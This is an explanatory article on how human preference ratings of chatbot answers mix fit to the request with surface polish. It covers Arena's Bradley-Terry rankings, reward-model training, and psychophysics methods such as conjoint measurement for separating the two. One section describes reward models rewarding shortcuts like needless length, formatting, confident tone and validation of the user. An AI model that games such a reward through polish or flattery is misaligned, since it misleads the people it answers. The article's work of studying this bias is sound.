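# Separating appropriateness from surface quality in human ratings of AI outputs

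## Background: what a preference rating mixes together

A preference rating is a person's judgment of how good an AI output is, given as a score or as a choice between two outputs. Companies and researchers collect large numbers of these ratings to rank chatbots and other generative systems and to train new ones. They want the ratings to reflect how well an output fits the request, but raters are also influenced by length, fluency, confident tone and tidy formatting. A single score or vote doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

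Suppose a home baker asks a chatbot how to stop dough sticking to a proofing basket, the wicker bowl in which a loaf rises before baking. One answer, two sentences long, is to dust the basket with rice flour, which absorbs less water than wheat flour, and to let the basket dry fully between uses. The other answer has a heading, six bullet points and a cheerful closing line, but it explains how to stop a baked loaf sticking to its tin by greasing the corners, lining the base with paper and letting the loaf cool for ten minutes. This advice is correct but doesn't help the baker, because the basket never goes into the oven. Some readers will still vote for the long answer, perhaps because they skim or because it looks carefully prepared. Their vote measures how much the answer pleased them overall, with its polish counting for it and its irrelevance against it.

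In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) assembled 419 pairs of outputs in which one follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often in a more polished tone or a better format. For 134 of the pairs, they took an instruction, found a closely related but different one in the same dataset, and paired a weak model's answer to the original with a stronger writer's answer to the related one. With a plain prompt, GPT-4, then a leading model, chose the answer that followed the instruction in 64% of these 134 pairs, compared with 93.5% of 100 pairs adapted from ordinary preference datasets. The gap overstates the everyday problem because the researchers kept only related-instruction pairs that had misled a panel of weaker AI judges.

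Expert annotators agreed with one another on 94% of the collection, compared with 66% and 63% in two earlier datasets of general preferences. Agreement was higher partly because pairs with no clear winner were discarded, and presumably also because annotators applied one criterion instead of weighing several.

### From votes to scores

A study can ask people to score each output on a scale or to choose the better of two outputs. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) explains that people need training to score consistently with one another, and that even a trained person's scale can shift from one day to the next. One popular image-quality dataset required seven rating sessions, each limited to a single type of distortion, and then eight more experiments to align their scales. Pairwise comparison avoids this calibration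 and is easier for people without training.

Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023 and now called Arena, uses paired comparisons for the same reason. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that so many different users would never apply one grading rubric consistently. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

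A vote of "both are bad" is an absolute judgment, and absolute judgments drift over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the mean share was 17.1%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the voting took place. Comparisons were therefore more stable than absolute judgments, but this does not show that they measure the right thing, since a constant preference for long answers would also produce no trend.

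To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single score *s* and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two models with equal scores each have a probability of one half of winning a vote, and the leader's probability approaches one as its lead grows. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero and measure the others from there. The site first used Elo ratings, the chess system, which updates after every game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS dropped that procedure in its *Chatbot Arena* update (2023) because most language models stay the same from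 week to week, so the order of the votes should not matter. LMSYS treats a tie as half a win and half a loss.

Arena still publishes its scores in chess-like units. *you dont know lmsys*, a walk-through of the arithmetic, gives the base as 10 and the scale factor as 400, so the formula is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)). On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. That 25-point gap gives Gemini 4 Carbon an expected win rate of about 54% against Claude Fable 5.2. The leader's 7-point margin over second place corresponds to 51%.

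With margins this thin, a stylistic habit that swayed four votes in every hundred would make up about the difference between eighth place and first. Arena tries to remove some of the effect of style by adding answer length and formatting as terms in the same regression.

The basic Bradley-Terry model cannot separate fit from style because it gives each competitor only one score. Suppose that each voter adds up how well an answer fits the request and how polished it looks, then compares the totals. The score then recovers the total, so a model with good fit and plain style can receive the same score as one with poor fit and polished style, however many votes are collected. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk note that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, usually because different aspects of the items decide different comparisons. Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between Arena's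 crowd and expert raters. This is some evidence that the crowd was not careless, but weaker evidence that style did not influence its votes, since the experts saw the same headings and bullet points.

### From votes to training

Developers also use this kind of data to train chatbots. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes the usual method. Developers start with a reward model, which takes a request *x* and a response *y* and returns a score *r(x, y)*. They adjust *r* until the response people preferred in each recorded pair tends to score higher than the one they rejected, using the Bradley-Terry formula with *r* in place of *s*. They then train a chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

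An error does more harm in a reward model than on a leaderboard. A leaderboard that overvalues length misranks some models, but a reward model that does so makes chatbots long-winded, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Leaderboards and reward models also share data. Arena's *FAQ* says the company may share visitors' conversations with model providers working to improve their systems.

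*RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining why a reward model prefers one response to another, sorts the possible reasons into substantive improvements and shortcuts. Substantive improvements are gains in correctness, reasoning, relevance, clarity, coverage or task completion. Shortcuts include unnecessary length, redundancy, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation of the user, when these increase the reward without a proportional gain in substance. This condition matters because formatting can be useful, as when a heading helps a reader find the answer.

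### Appropriateness and surface quality

*Appropriateness* is how well an output fits the particular request or context. *Surface quality* covers the properties that can please a rater whatever the request: fluency, length, formatting, a confident tone or, in animation, smooth motion. This distinction follows one that evaluators of language systems already draw. In *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, Shimorina and Belz (2021) provide a form for researchers to record how they ran a human evaluation, including whether people judged an output in its own right or relative to the input.

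The form also allows for a frame of reference outside the system. The copy of the form in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a paper on preserving the meaning of legal sentences, gives factual accuracy as an example, which evaluators check against knowledge of the world. Its example of quality relative to the input is answerability, meaning whether the input contains the answer to a question the system generated.

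"Substance" is a loose term that covers both correctness and relevance, and an answer can have one without the other. The long answer about bread tins is correct but doesn't address the baker's question. Advice to dust the basket with icing sugar would address it, but would be wrong. Changing the question could make the tin answer relevant, but it could not make a false statement true. An experiment that varies only the request will therefore detect relevance and mostly miss correctness.

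### Crossing responses with requests

The two bread answers competing for one vote differ in both polish and fit. Each property is a *confound* for the other, because the two vary together and an observer can mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Experimenters deal with confounds by varying properties separately. They call each property they vary a *factor* and its values *levels*. A *crossed* (or factorial) design presents the combinations of levels from two or more factors.

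Here the factors can be the request and the response. The second request is how to stop a loaf sticking to its tin, and raters see both answers under both requests. The ratings below, out of ten, are invented.

| | Short answer about baskets | Long answer about tins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request about the basket | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Request about the tin | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 7.5 | |

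A *main effect* is how much the ratings change when one factor changes, averaged over the levels of the others. The long answer averages 7.5 and the short one 3.5, a main effect of 4 points. Changing the request has no main effect, since both rows average 5.5. An *interaction* is how much the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The long answer is rated 1 point higher than the short one under the basket request and 7 points higher under the tin request, so the interaction is large.

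Comparing matched and mismatched outputs shows the interaction more directly. An output is *matched* when it appears with the request it was made for and *mismatched* when it appears with another. The matched cells, 5 and 9, average 7, and the mismatched cells, 6 and 2, average 4, so fit is worth 3 points. The long answer has a general advantage of 4 points. Fit raises its lead to 7 under the tin request and lowers it to 1 under the basket request. A study that used only the basket request would report a slight preference for the long answer, and could not show that a 4-point advantage and a 3-point handicap had nearly cancelled out.

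In symbols, the rating of response *y* under request *x* is

rating(x, y) = m + a_x + b_y + f_xy

where *m* is the overall average, *a* is what raters give any response to that request, *b* is what the response earns under any request, and *f* is what remains for the particular pairing. Surface quality belongs to the response alone, so it sits in *b*. Appropriateness belongs to the pairing of response and request, so it sits in *f*, the interaction. Compare two responses to one request and *a* cancels, which leaves the difference in *b* plus the difference in *f*. Arena's votes are all of this kind, because each pair of answers appears only under the request that produced it. More votes estimate the sum more precisely and do nothing to split it.

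The split is less clean in practice than in the table, because *b* includes both surface quality and every other property that a response keeps under both requests. The most important of these other properties is correctness, because a false answer loses points under either request. The 4-point main effect would measure polish alone only if the two answers were equally accurate.

Style can also be part of the interaction. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a preference as a weighted mix of attributes such as accuracy, politeness and length. The weights depend on the request, so accuracy far outweighs politeness when someone wants a fact. *RMGAP* (2026), a test for reward models, uses this dependence. A language model takes several responses to one prompt and writes a new prompt that only a chosen response logically fits, without naming any stylistic trait.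 For example, a terse answer might suit someone reading on a phone in a shop, while a long one might suit a student revising for an exam. Under the definitions above, length that suits the request counts as appropriateness, and only the part of its appeal that remains when the request changes counts as surface quality.

If fit is a property of the pairing, a response that fits should contain information about its request. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) applies this idea with a decoder meant to recover the prompt from the response. It tests the decoder on 300 preference pairs and on versions of the preferred responses rewritten in another style with the facts kept. The decoder's accuracy at telling preferred responses from rejected ones stayed near 50%. The paper presents this as evidence that the decoder's signal is independent of human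 preference. It may also mean that both responses in an ordinary pair address the request, leaving little difference in relevance to detect.

### The precedent in psychophysics

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Gustav Fechner set out many of its classical methods in 1860. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone introduced a way to build a scale from pairwise comparisons. He applied it to weights and handwriting, and soon to attitudes, which have no physical quantity to check the scale against. His model differs only slightly from Bradley and Terry's.

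The field has long faced the problem that the bread answers illustrate. A listener judging the loudness of a tone also hears its pitch, and a change of pitch can alter how loud the tone seems even at the same physical intensity. Experimenters therefore vary both properties in combination. One method, conjoint measurement, uses comparisons between the combinations to estimate how much each property contributes to the judgment. These experimenters can set a tone's intensity and frequency with an instrument. A rating study has no such instrument for how well an answer fits a question, so it has to create the levels of that factor itself, for instance by moving an answer from one request to another.

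## How psychophysics measures one attribute while another varies

Researchers who study the perception of gloss, or shininess, use rendering software to control how much light a simulated surface reflects like a mirror, and separately how bumpy or dark it is. They show people pairs of surfaces, ask which looks glossier, and estimate how much bumpiness or darkness affected the choices. Gloss is the relevant property, and bumpiness or darkness, which observers should ignore, is the irrelevant one.

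### A model of the observer

In *Conjoint Measurement of Gloss and Surface Texture*, Ho, Landy and Maloney (2008) crossed five levels of gloss with five levels of bumpiness, which gave 25 kinds of dark green surface. Six people judged which of two surfaces looked glossier, and another six judged which looked bumpier. On each trial, the observer saw one surface for 400 milliseconds, a blank screen for 200, and a second surface for 400. The researchers rendered four versions of each kind of surface, with the bumps in different places, to make it harder to answer from memory of a particular pattern.

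Their model of the gloss task starts from the assumption that both properties contribute to how glossy a surface looks. Gloss level *i* contributes an amount G_i and bumpiness level *j* contributes B_j:

perceived gloss(i, j) = G_i + B_j

The observer compares two surfaces by taking the difference, which includes some random error ε:

Δ = (G_i + B_j) − (G_k + B_l) + ε

If Δ is above zero, the observer chooses the first surface, and otherwise the second. The error follows a bell curve with the same spread on every trial. If the observer can ignore the bumps completely, every B is zero.

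As with Arena's scores, a computer searches for the values of G and B that make the recorded choices most probable. This principle is called maximum likelihood, which gives the method its name, maximum likelihood conjoint measurement. *Maximum Likelihood Conjoint Measurement in R* (Knoblauch, Tandeau and Maloney, 2009) shows that standard regression software can do the search, because the model is a probit regression, which uses the bell curve to turn differences into probabilities. Bradley and Terry's formula uses a very similar curve. Unlike Arena's model, the gloss model can split each total into two parts, because every level of gloss appears with every level of bumpiness.

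In an invented example, the five gloss levels contribute 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to perceived gloss, the five bumpiness levels contribute 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 1. A surface with gloss level 3 and the least bumpiness has a perceived gloss of 2 + 0 = 2. A surface with gloss level 2 and the most bumpiness has a perceived gloss of 1 + 1 = 2. The observer will choose each surface half the time, although the first is physically glossier. If bumpiness had no effect, the observer would choose the first surface 84% of the time.

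### Three accounts of the same choices

Researchers compare three versions of this model. They are nested, meaning that each is a special case of the next.

| Model | What determines perceived gloss | Free values in a 5 × 5 design |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The gloss level alone | 4 |
| Additive | The gloss level, plus a fixed amount for each bumpiness level | 8 |
| Full | A separate value for each combination, which allows any interaction | 24 |

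As in Arena's ranking, the researchers can fix one value on each scale at zero. That leaves four values to estimate for gloss in the independent model, four more for bumpiness in the additive model, and 24 for the 25 combinations in the full model. Doubling every value and the error would also change nothing, so they fix the spread of the error at 1.

The 25 surfaces form 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs. In 50 of them the two surfaces have the same gloss, and in another 50 they have the same bumpiness. In 100 pairs one surface is both glossier and bumpier than the other, so an observer who confuses the properties will usually still answer correctly. In the remaining 100 the glossier surface is less bumpy, and these pairs show most directly how much extra bumpiness makes up for one step less gloss.

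A model with more free values always fits at least as well, so the likelihood ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would allow. The test takes the logarithm of the probability that each model assigns to the observer's actual choices (the log-likelihood), doubles the difference between the two models, and compares the result with a threshold that rises with the number of added values. For one person who judged bumpiness, Ho and colleagues report log-likelihoods of −239.92 for the independent model, −188.56 for the additive and −182.05 for the full. Moving from independent to additive gives 2 × 51.36 = 102.7 for four extra values, far above the threshold of about 13.7. Moving from additive to full gives 13.0 for 16 extra values, well below the threshold of 32.6. Gloss therefore affected this person's judgments of bumpiness, and the additive model is enough to describe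 how.

"Interaction" means something different here than it did in the bread example, where the factors were the request and the response, and fit was their interaction. In a gloss experiment, both factors are attributes of a single surface. To copy this design, a rating study would have to make fit itself one factor, with levels such as off topic, partly on topic and on topic, and polish the other. Under the additive model, polish would add as much to the appeal of an irrelevant answer as to that of a relevant one. The full model allows for the possibility that polish might add more or less when an answer fits.

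### What the gloss experiments found

Hansmann-Roth and Mamassian (2017), in *A Glossy Simultaneous Contrast*, replaced bumpiness with lightness, running from dark to light gray. Before the main experiment, they measured how people perceived ten surfaces for each property and used the results to choose five levels that looked evenly spaced. Six people then judged gloss and six judged lightness, over 900 trials each.

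Hansmann-Roth and Mamassian studied gloss again in *Perceiving gloss through transparency* (2025). They placed four objects of different gloss behind four see-through layers that ranged from black to white. Such a layer reduces the contrast between a highlight and the surface around it, so observers had to discount that change to judge the object's gloss. Eight people each completed 480 trials, four for each of the 120 pairs.

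The table gives the irrelevant property's effect as a share of the range that the relevant property produced. The last two columns give the number of observers for whom the likelihood ratio test favored the larger model.

| Study | Judged property | Irrelevant property | Effect | Additive beats independent | Full beats additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Gloss | Bumpiness | 27% | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
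| Ho and colleagues | Bumpiness | Gloss | 11% | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hansmann-Roth and Mamassian, 2017 | Gloss | Lightness | 32% | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hansmann-Roth and Mamassian, 2017 | Lightness | Gloss | 12% | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Hansmann-Roth and Mamassian, 2025 | Gloss | Transparent layer | 16% | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Bumpier surfaces looked glossier, and vice versa. Lighter surfaces and lighter layers made gloss look weaker. Most observers could not fully ignore the irrelevant property, even though they knew which one to judge. Lightness affected gloss nearly three times as much as gloss affected lightness.

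The percentages depend on the levels the experimenters chose. If Ho and colleagues had used a narrower range of gloss, the same bumps would have produced a larger percentage. Likewise, in a rating study, a finding that formatting counts for a fifth as much as relevance would depend on how irrelevant the worst answers were.

The additive model described most observers well, but passing the test doesn't prove additivity, since a small interaction can go undetected in a few hundred choices from one person. The model also clearly fails in some cases. Qi, Chantler and colleagues (2015), in *The joint effect of mesoscale and microscale roughness on perceived gloss*, crossed two kinds of roughness, one in the shape of the surface and one in how sharply it reflects light. Both affected the gloss that eight observers perceived, but the additive model could not describe their combined effect.

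In a second experiment in the 2017 study, Hansmann-Roth and Mamassian kept the gloss and shade of a central patch constant while varying both in the background. Observers' judgments of the patch shifted systematically with the background rather than varying randomly, and a dark surround made the patch look lighter. A rater comparing two equally relevant chatbot answers is in a similar position, because the answers differ only in style.

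Ho and colleagues suggest that bumps look shiny because the visual system relies on simple statistics of the image, such as the pattern of bright highlights, which change with both gloss and shape. On this account, the error comes from imperfectly learned cues, and practice at looking at and touching surfaces might reduce it, though they did not test that.

### Testing additivity from order alone

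Maximum likelihood conjoint measurement assumes a particular kind of random error. An older theory, additive conjoint measurement, needs only the order of the judgments. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey presented it in 1964, partly in answer to a British scientific committee that had declared psychological measurement impossible in 1940 on the grounds that nobody can add sensations together as one lays rods end to end. Luce and Tukey proved that measurement does not require this operation if two factors jointly determine an order that meets certain conditions. Luce (1965) uses kinetic energy as an example. Given only the order of moving bodies by energy, one can construct a scale for the contribution of mass and another for that of velocity whose sum reproduces the order.

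One condition, called independence or single cancellation, is that the levels of one factor keep the same order at every level of the other. If a surface with gloss level 4 looks glossier than one with level 3 when both are smooth, it must also look glossier when both are equally bumpy.

Double cancellation is more demanding. Write (a, p) for a surface with gloss level *a* and bumpiness level *p*, and ≥ for "looks at least as glossy as". Suppose an observer judges that

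(a, p) ≥ (b, r) and (b, q) ≥ (c, p)

If perceived gloss is a sum of two contributions, these judgments mean that

G_a + B_p ≥ G_b + B_r
G_b + B_q ≥ G_c + B_p

Add the two lines. G_b and B_p now stand on both sides, and cancelling them leaves

G_a + B_q ≥ G_c + B_r

The observer must therefore judge (a, q) to be at least as glossy as (c, r). If the observer consistently judges (a, q) to be less glossy, no additive scales can reproduce the answers.

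Schneider and Cohen (1997), in *Binaural additivity of loudness in children and adults*, applied this test to hearing. They crossed six intensities of noise in the left ear with six in the right and asked listeners which of two combinations was louder. They presented 225 of the 630 possible pairs, leaving out those in which one combination was at least as intense as the other in both ears. Each listener judged each pair once, and the majority determined the order. Among 20 adults, the first two judgments of the test held in 210 cases, and the third contradicted them in only three. Children of six and seven did nearly as well, because they only had to say which sound was louder, not put a number on it.

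Asking for numbers would have introduced another problem. An earlier study had people rate the loudness of noise with numbers and found an interaction between the ears, but Schneider and Cohen point out that this might reflect how people use numbers. Suppose raters give two plain answers 2 and 4, and the polished versions 4 and 8. The polish seems to add 2 points to one and 4 to the other, which is an interaction. But both ratings double, so the gains are equal on a logarithmic scale, and the ratings alone can't show which scale matches the raters' impressions.

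This objection does not apply to the interaction in the bread example. Changing the request from the tin to the basket raised the short answer's rating and lowered the long one's. Stretching or squeezing a rating scale can change the size of a difference but not its direction, so the request must really have affected the two answers differently.

Gigerenzer and Strube (1983), in *Are There Limits to Binaural Additivity of Loudness?*, show that a test of double cancellation can be too easy to pass. An influential 1972 study needed 2,592 comparisons but collected only 450. Its researchers filled in the rest, more than 82% of the data, by assuming that a sound at least as intense in both ears is louder. Gigerenzer and Strube calculated that these assumed values alone would satisfy double cancellation in every case where it could be checked. For their own experiment, they chose tones with large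 intensity differences between the ears and had 12 listeners adjust one tone until two combinations sounded equally loud. Additivity failed in 33 of 48 tests. They propose that when the difference is large, the ear receiving the louder sound suppresses the other.

Two factors can have additive effects over a narrow range but not over a wide one. Tidy formatting might add the same amount to the ratings of all answers that more or less address the request, but much less to the rating of an answer about the wrong subject. A study that included only answers that address the request would not detect this difference.

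### Garner's filtering task

Preference judgments show that an irrelevant property had an effect. The psychologist Wendell Garner devised a test of whether people can ignore such a property at all, using the speed and accuracy of simple classifications. Fitousi (2021), in *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces*, applied it to two attributes of photographed faces, emotion and gender. When the task is to classify emotion, the blocks of trials are as follows:

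- In a *baseline* block the irrelevant attribute stays fixed. All the faces are men, for instance, and the observer sorts them into angry and happy.
- In a *filtering* block, men and women appear at random, and the observer still sorts by emotion.
- In a *correlated* block the two attributes change together, so that every angry face is a man's and every happy face a woman's, or the reverse.

Garner interference is the average response time in filtering blocks minus that in baseline blocks. Redundancy gain is the average response time in baseline blocks minus that in correlated blocks. Garner called two attributes integral when they produce both effects, as the hue and saturation of a color do. Shape and color are separable because people can attend to one and ignore the other, so response times are about the same in all three types of block. One attribute can also interfere with judgments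 of another without the reverse happening.

Fitousi had 28 students complete 720 trials each. Responses were about as fast and accurate in filtering blocks as in baseline blocks, so by this measure people could ignore gender while judging emotion, and emotion while judging gender. But in the emotion task, people classified angry men faster than angry women and made more errors with happy men than with happy women. Blocks that paired anger with men and happiness with women also produced a redundancy gain, while the opposite pairing produced none.

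Average interference can thus be absent even when particular combinations are biased. Slower responses in a filtering block can also suggest interference where there is none. Blunden, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions*, note that a filtering block contains four kinds of stimulus while a baseline block contains two, so people may slow down only because there are more stimuli to confuse.

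### A change in perception or in the rule for answering

Suppose a rater is more likely to say that an answer fits the request when it is well formatted. The formatting may make the answer seem more relevant. Or the rater may perceive its relevance accurately but require less relevance before saying yes, perhaps because a tidy answer seems to deserve the benefit of the doubt. Neither the B values in a gloss experiment nor Garner's response times can distinguish between these two explanations.

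General recognition theory, which F. Gregory Ashby and James Townsend introduced in 1986, defines each possibility precisely. *Testing Separability and Independence of Perceptual Dimensions with General Recognition Theory* (Soto, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) explains the theory using faces that vary in gender and expression. The same photograph produces a slightly different impression each time a person sees it. These impressions form a cloud of points when plotted with perceived expression on one axis and perceived gender on the other. Photographs of a happy man, a happy woman, a sad man and a sad woman produce four clouds. Boundaries divide the space into regions, and the observer's answer depends on which region the impression falls in.

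*Perceptual separability* of expression from gender means that the clouds for happy men and happy women have the same position and spread along the expression axis, and likewise for sad ones. *Decisional separability* means that the boundary between answering "happy" and "sad" is in the same place for both genders. The theory's third concept, *perceptual independence*, concerns a single stimulus. It fails if, for example, the same face tends to look sadder on occasions when it looks more feminine.

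To estimate the clouds and boundaries, researchers usually run a two-by-two identification task, in which the observer sees one stimulus at a time and reports its level on both attributes. The stimuli must be hard enough to identify that observers make errors, because which stimuli they confuse, and in which direction, indicates where the clouds overlap.

An invented example shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose the perceived relevance of plain answers averages 2 when they fit the request and 0 when they don't, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case, and the rater accepts any answer above 1. The rater then accepts 84% of the answers that fit and 16% of those that don't. These figures rise to 93% and 31% if formatting raises the perceived relevance of every answer by half a point. They rise by the same amount if formatting leaves perceived relevance unchanged but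 lowers the rater's threshold by half a point. If formatting instead raises perceived relevance by a full point only for answers that don't fit, the figures are 84% and 50%, and the rater has become worse at telling the two kinds apart. A lower threshold alone cannot produce this pattern, so the pattern is evidence that formatting changed perception.

Soto and colleagues report that traditional analyses of the two-by-two task have the same difficulty, and that the full model has too many free values for one person's data. They recommend a newer version that is fitted to all participants' data together. It assumes that everyone perceives the stimuli similarly, but allows people to differ in where they place the boundaries and how much attention they give each attribute. The separation depends on that assumption, so the result is unreliable if the assumption is wrong.

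Fitousi used the same faces in an untimed identification task and analyzed the errors with general recognition theory. The bias toward angry men and happy women came from both perception and the rule participants used to choose their answers, although the filtering task had shown no interference.

If polish changes only raters' threshold for calling an answer relevant, a clearer instruction or a stricter definition of relevance might correct the ratings. But if polish makes raters perceive the answer as more relevant, they may follow the same instruction faithfully and still be wrong.

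### What text may violate

Each of these methods relies on properties of its stimuli that surfaces and tones have and that written answers may lack.

*Ordered levels.* Ho and colleagues first tested whether each observer could order the surfaces by gloss when bumpiness was constant, and by bumpiness when gloss was constant. They excluded one person who scored below 90%. Raters may not be able to order answers by fit this reliably, because two raters can disagree about which of two partly relevant answers is closer to the request. Raters may also prefer a medium-length answer to both a short one and a long one, so surface quality can rise and then fall as length increases. Maximum likelihood conjoint measurement can describe this pattern, because its B values can rise and fall in the same way. Double cancellation also allows it if the preferred length is the same at every level of fit. If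 people like long answers only when they are relevant, even single cancellation fails. Garner's task and the two-by-two identification task need only two levels of each attribute, but raters must be able to recognize them.

*Independent control.* Rendering software can change bumpiness without changing the gloss setting. But a writer who makes an answer more confident may also remove a justified warning, and one who makes it longer may add relevant content. Any such side effect is counted in the wrong scale, and collecting more judgments will not reveal it. All of the methods share this weakness. General recognition theory, for example, would treat an accidental improvement in relevance as a failure of perceptual separability, even if the rater had judged both answers perfectly.

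The closest precedent for studying a property like fit, which software cannot set directly, is work on *metallicity*, the appearance of being made from metal. In *Low level visual features support robust material perception in the judgement of metallicity*, Harvey and Smithson (2021) varied the smoothness of a simulated metal and the bumpiness of its transparent coating, and asked which of two objects was more likely to be metal. They estimated how much each setting contributed to these judgments, although neither setting defines metallicity. Researchers could similarly vary properties of a text that they can control, such as how many parts of a request an answer addresses, and estimate how much each contributes to judgments of fit.

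Psychophysical experiments collect many trials from each observer. Participants in the gloss experiments made between 480 and 975 choices each, and those in Harvey and Smithson's study made 1,300. A choice between surfaces takes a few seconds. Someone who needed a minute to read and compare two chatbot answers would spend 15 hours on 900 pairs, and would soon be answering from memory. Harvey and Smithson prevented direct comparison of images by never showing two objects at the same rotation in one trial. The equivalent for text is to write several different answers for each combination of attribute levels, which multiplies the work of controlling those attributes.

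Using fewer levels requires far fewer comparisons. A three-by-three design has nine stimuli and 36 pairs, with 2, 4 and 8 free values under the three models. The pairs can also be divided among many raters, but the combined data then describe an average that may not match any individual rater. If half the raters reward length and half penalize it equally, the estimated effect of length will be close to zero, even though length biases every rater.

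In Garner's task, a slower answer indicates interference. Response times are harder to interpret for texts, because a longer text takes longer to read even if its length doesn't affect the judgment. Any test of whether raters can ignore length would have to measure their choices or correct for reading time.

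## Asking raters for separate scores

Before running a crossed experiment, a researcher can ask raters for one score for how well an answer fits the request and another for how well it is written, and tell them to keep the two apart. This is easier than a crossed experiment because it adds only one question to the form, but it works only as far as raters can follow the instruction.

When separate scores fail to measure separate attributes, the reason is usually the *halo effect*. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines it as a rater's overall impression of something influencing the ratings of its specific attributes. For example, a reader who likes the cheerful tone of an answer might also score it higher for relevance. A correlation between two scores is only weak evidence of a halo effect. *Professional Quality and Empathy of Responses Provided by AI and Dentists*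 compared ChatGPT's answers to patients with those of dentists, and found that ratings of empathy and of quality, from two surveys, correlated at 0.81. A kind tone may have improved people's opinion of the dentistry, or the kinder answers may also have been better. To find out, a researcher has to change one attribute, keep the other the same, and see whether the score for the unchanged one moves.

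### Sound and picture

Television engineers can easily test whether sound quality affects ratings of the picture, and vice versa, because they can degrade the two separately. Beerends and De Caluwe (1999), in *The Influence of Video Quality on Perceived Audio Quality and Vice Versa*, combined four levels of sound, from CD to telephone quality, with four levels of picture sharpness. The picture shifted people's ratings by about 1.2 points on a nine-point scale when they judged only the sound, and the sound shifted their ratings by about 0.2 points when they judged only the picture.

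Some of that asymmetry may come from the choice of levels. Pinson, Ingram and Webster (2011) report that, when each signal in this experiment was rated alone, the pictures scored from 2 to 8 and the sound only from 3 to 7. But if the sound had covered as wide a range, and its effect had grown in proportion, the 0.2 would have risen only to 0.3, so viewers do seem to find it harder to ignore a picture than a soundtrack.

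The effect can be small. *Reports on Progress* describes experiments at the University of Surrey in which adding a picture to a soundtrack changed the grades for the sound by at most 3%. An engaging film raised the grades, dull static pictures seem to have lowered them, and some listeners were affected more than others.

Pinson and colleagues were interested in the overall score. They compared 13 experiments in which people rated the sound alone, the picture alone, and the complete clip. Four of the experiments had concluded that the picture matters more to the overall score. In all four, the sound had covered a narrower range of quality than the picture, between 47% and 84% as wide. In their own experiment, with 54 viewers, Pinson and colleagues made the ranges roughly equal, and sound and picture then had about the same influence. As with gloss and bumpiness, an attribute's apparent weight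 depends on the levels tested. On a five-point scale, this formula predicted the overall scores well:

overall = 0.96 + 0.19 × sound × picture

Because the formula multiplies the sound and picture scores, improving the sound from 2 to 4 adds 0.76 points when the picture scores 2 and 1.52 points when it scores 4. Polish might likewise add more to a relevant text answer than to an irrelevant one, but the evidence for multiplying over adding is mixed. A formula that adds the two scores did nearly as well in the same experiment (it correlated 0.94 with the actual scores, against 0.96 for the multiplying formula) and much better in one of the older experiments.

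### Gestures with the wrong speech

Degrading a soundtrack does not show whether people can ignore quality when judging fit. The GENEA Challenge, a joint evaluation of systems that generate gestures for a talking animated figure, tested this in 2020. In *A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data*, Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues (2021) had seven systems animate the same figure to the same recordings of an actor's speech. They also showed the actor's own movements, recorded as he spoke, and a mismatched version that paired those movements with a different part of his speech. The mismatched clips should look perfectly human but fit the words no better than chance.

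The researchers ran two studies, each with 125 raters. In one, people watched silent clips and rated from 0 to 100 how human-like the motion looked. In the other, people also heard the speech and rated how appropriate the gestures were for the speech. The researchers told the second group to ignore the quality of the motion.

| Source of the motion | Human-likeness (median) | Appropriateness (median) |
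|---|---|---|
| Actor, own speech | 72 | 81 |
| Actor, other speech | not rated separately (same movements) | 56 |
| System SC, the most appropriate | 57 | 50 |
| System SD, the most human-like | 60 | 49 |
| System SE | 49 | 47 |
| Older system using only the transcript | 55 | 38 |

The mismatched gestures came second for appropriateness, above the output of every system, even though the systems had generated their motion for the speech in question and the mismatched gestures were unrelated to it. In a later analysis, *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge*, Kucherenko, Wolfert and colleagues (2023) found that the two ratings of the same clip correlated at 0.51. They attribute the mismatched clips' high score to the natural look of the motion. For the 2022 challenge, they replaced the method with a comparison between each system's matched motion and its own mismatched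 motion.

Their explanation is probably right, but the result has other possible causes. The same man spoke in every recording, so his gestures for one sentence may have had a tempo that suited another, while a stiff or sluggish animation may suit no speech at all. The 2021 report suggests that the recordings contained few pauses, which would make a mismatch harder to notice. A good system may also produce motion that both looks better and fits the speech better, which would create a correlation without any halo effect.

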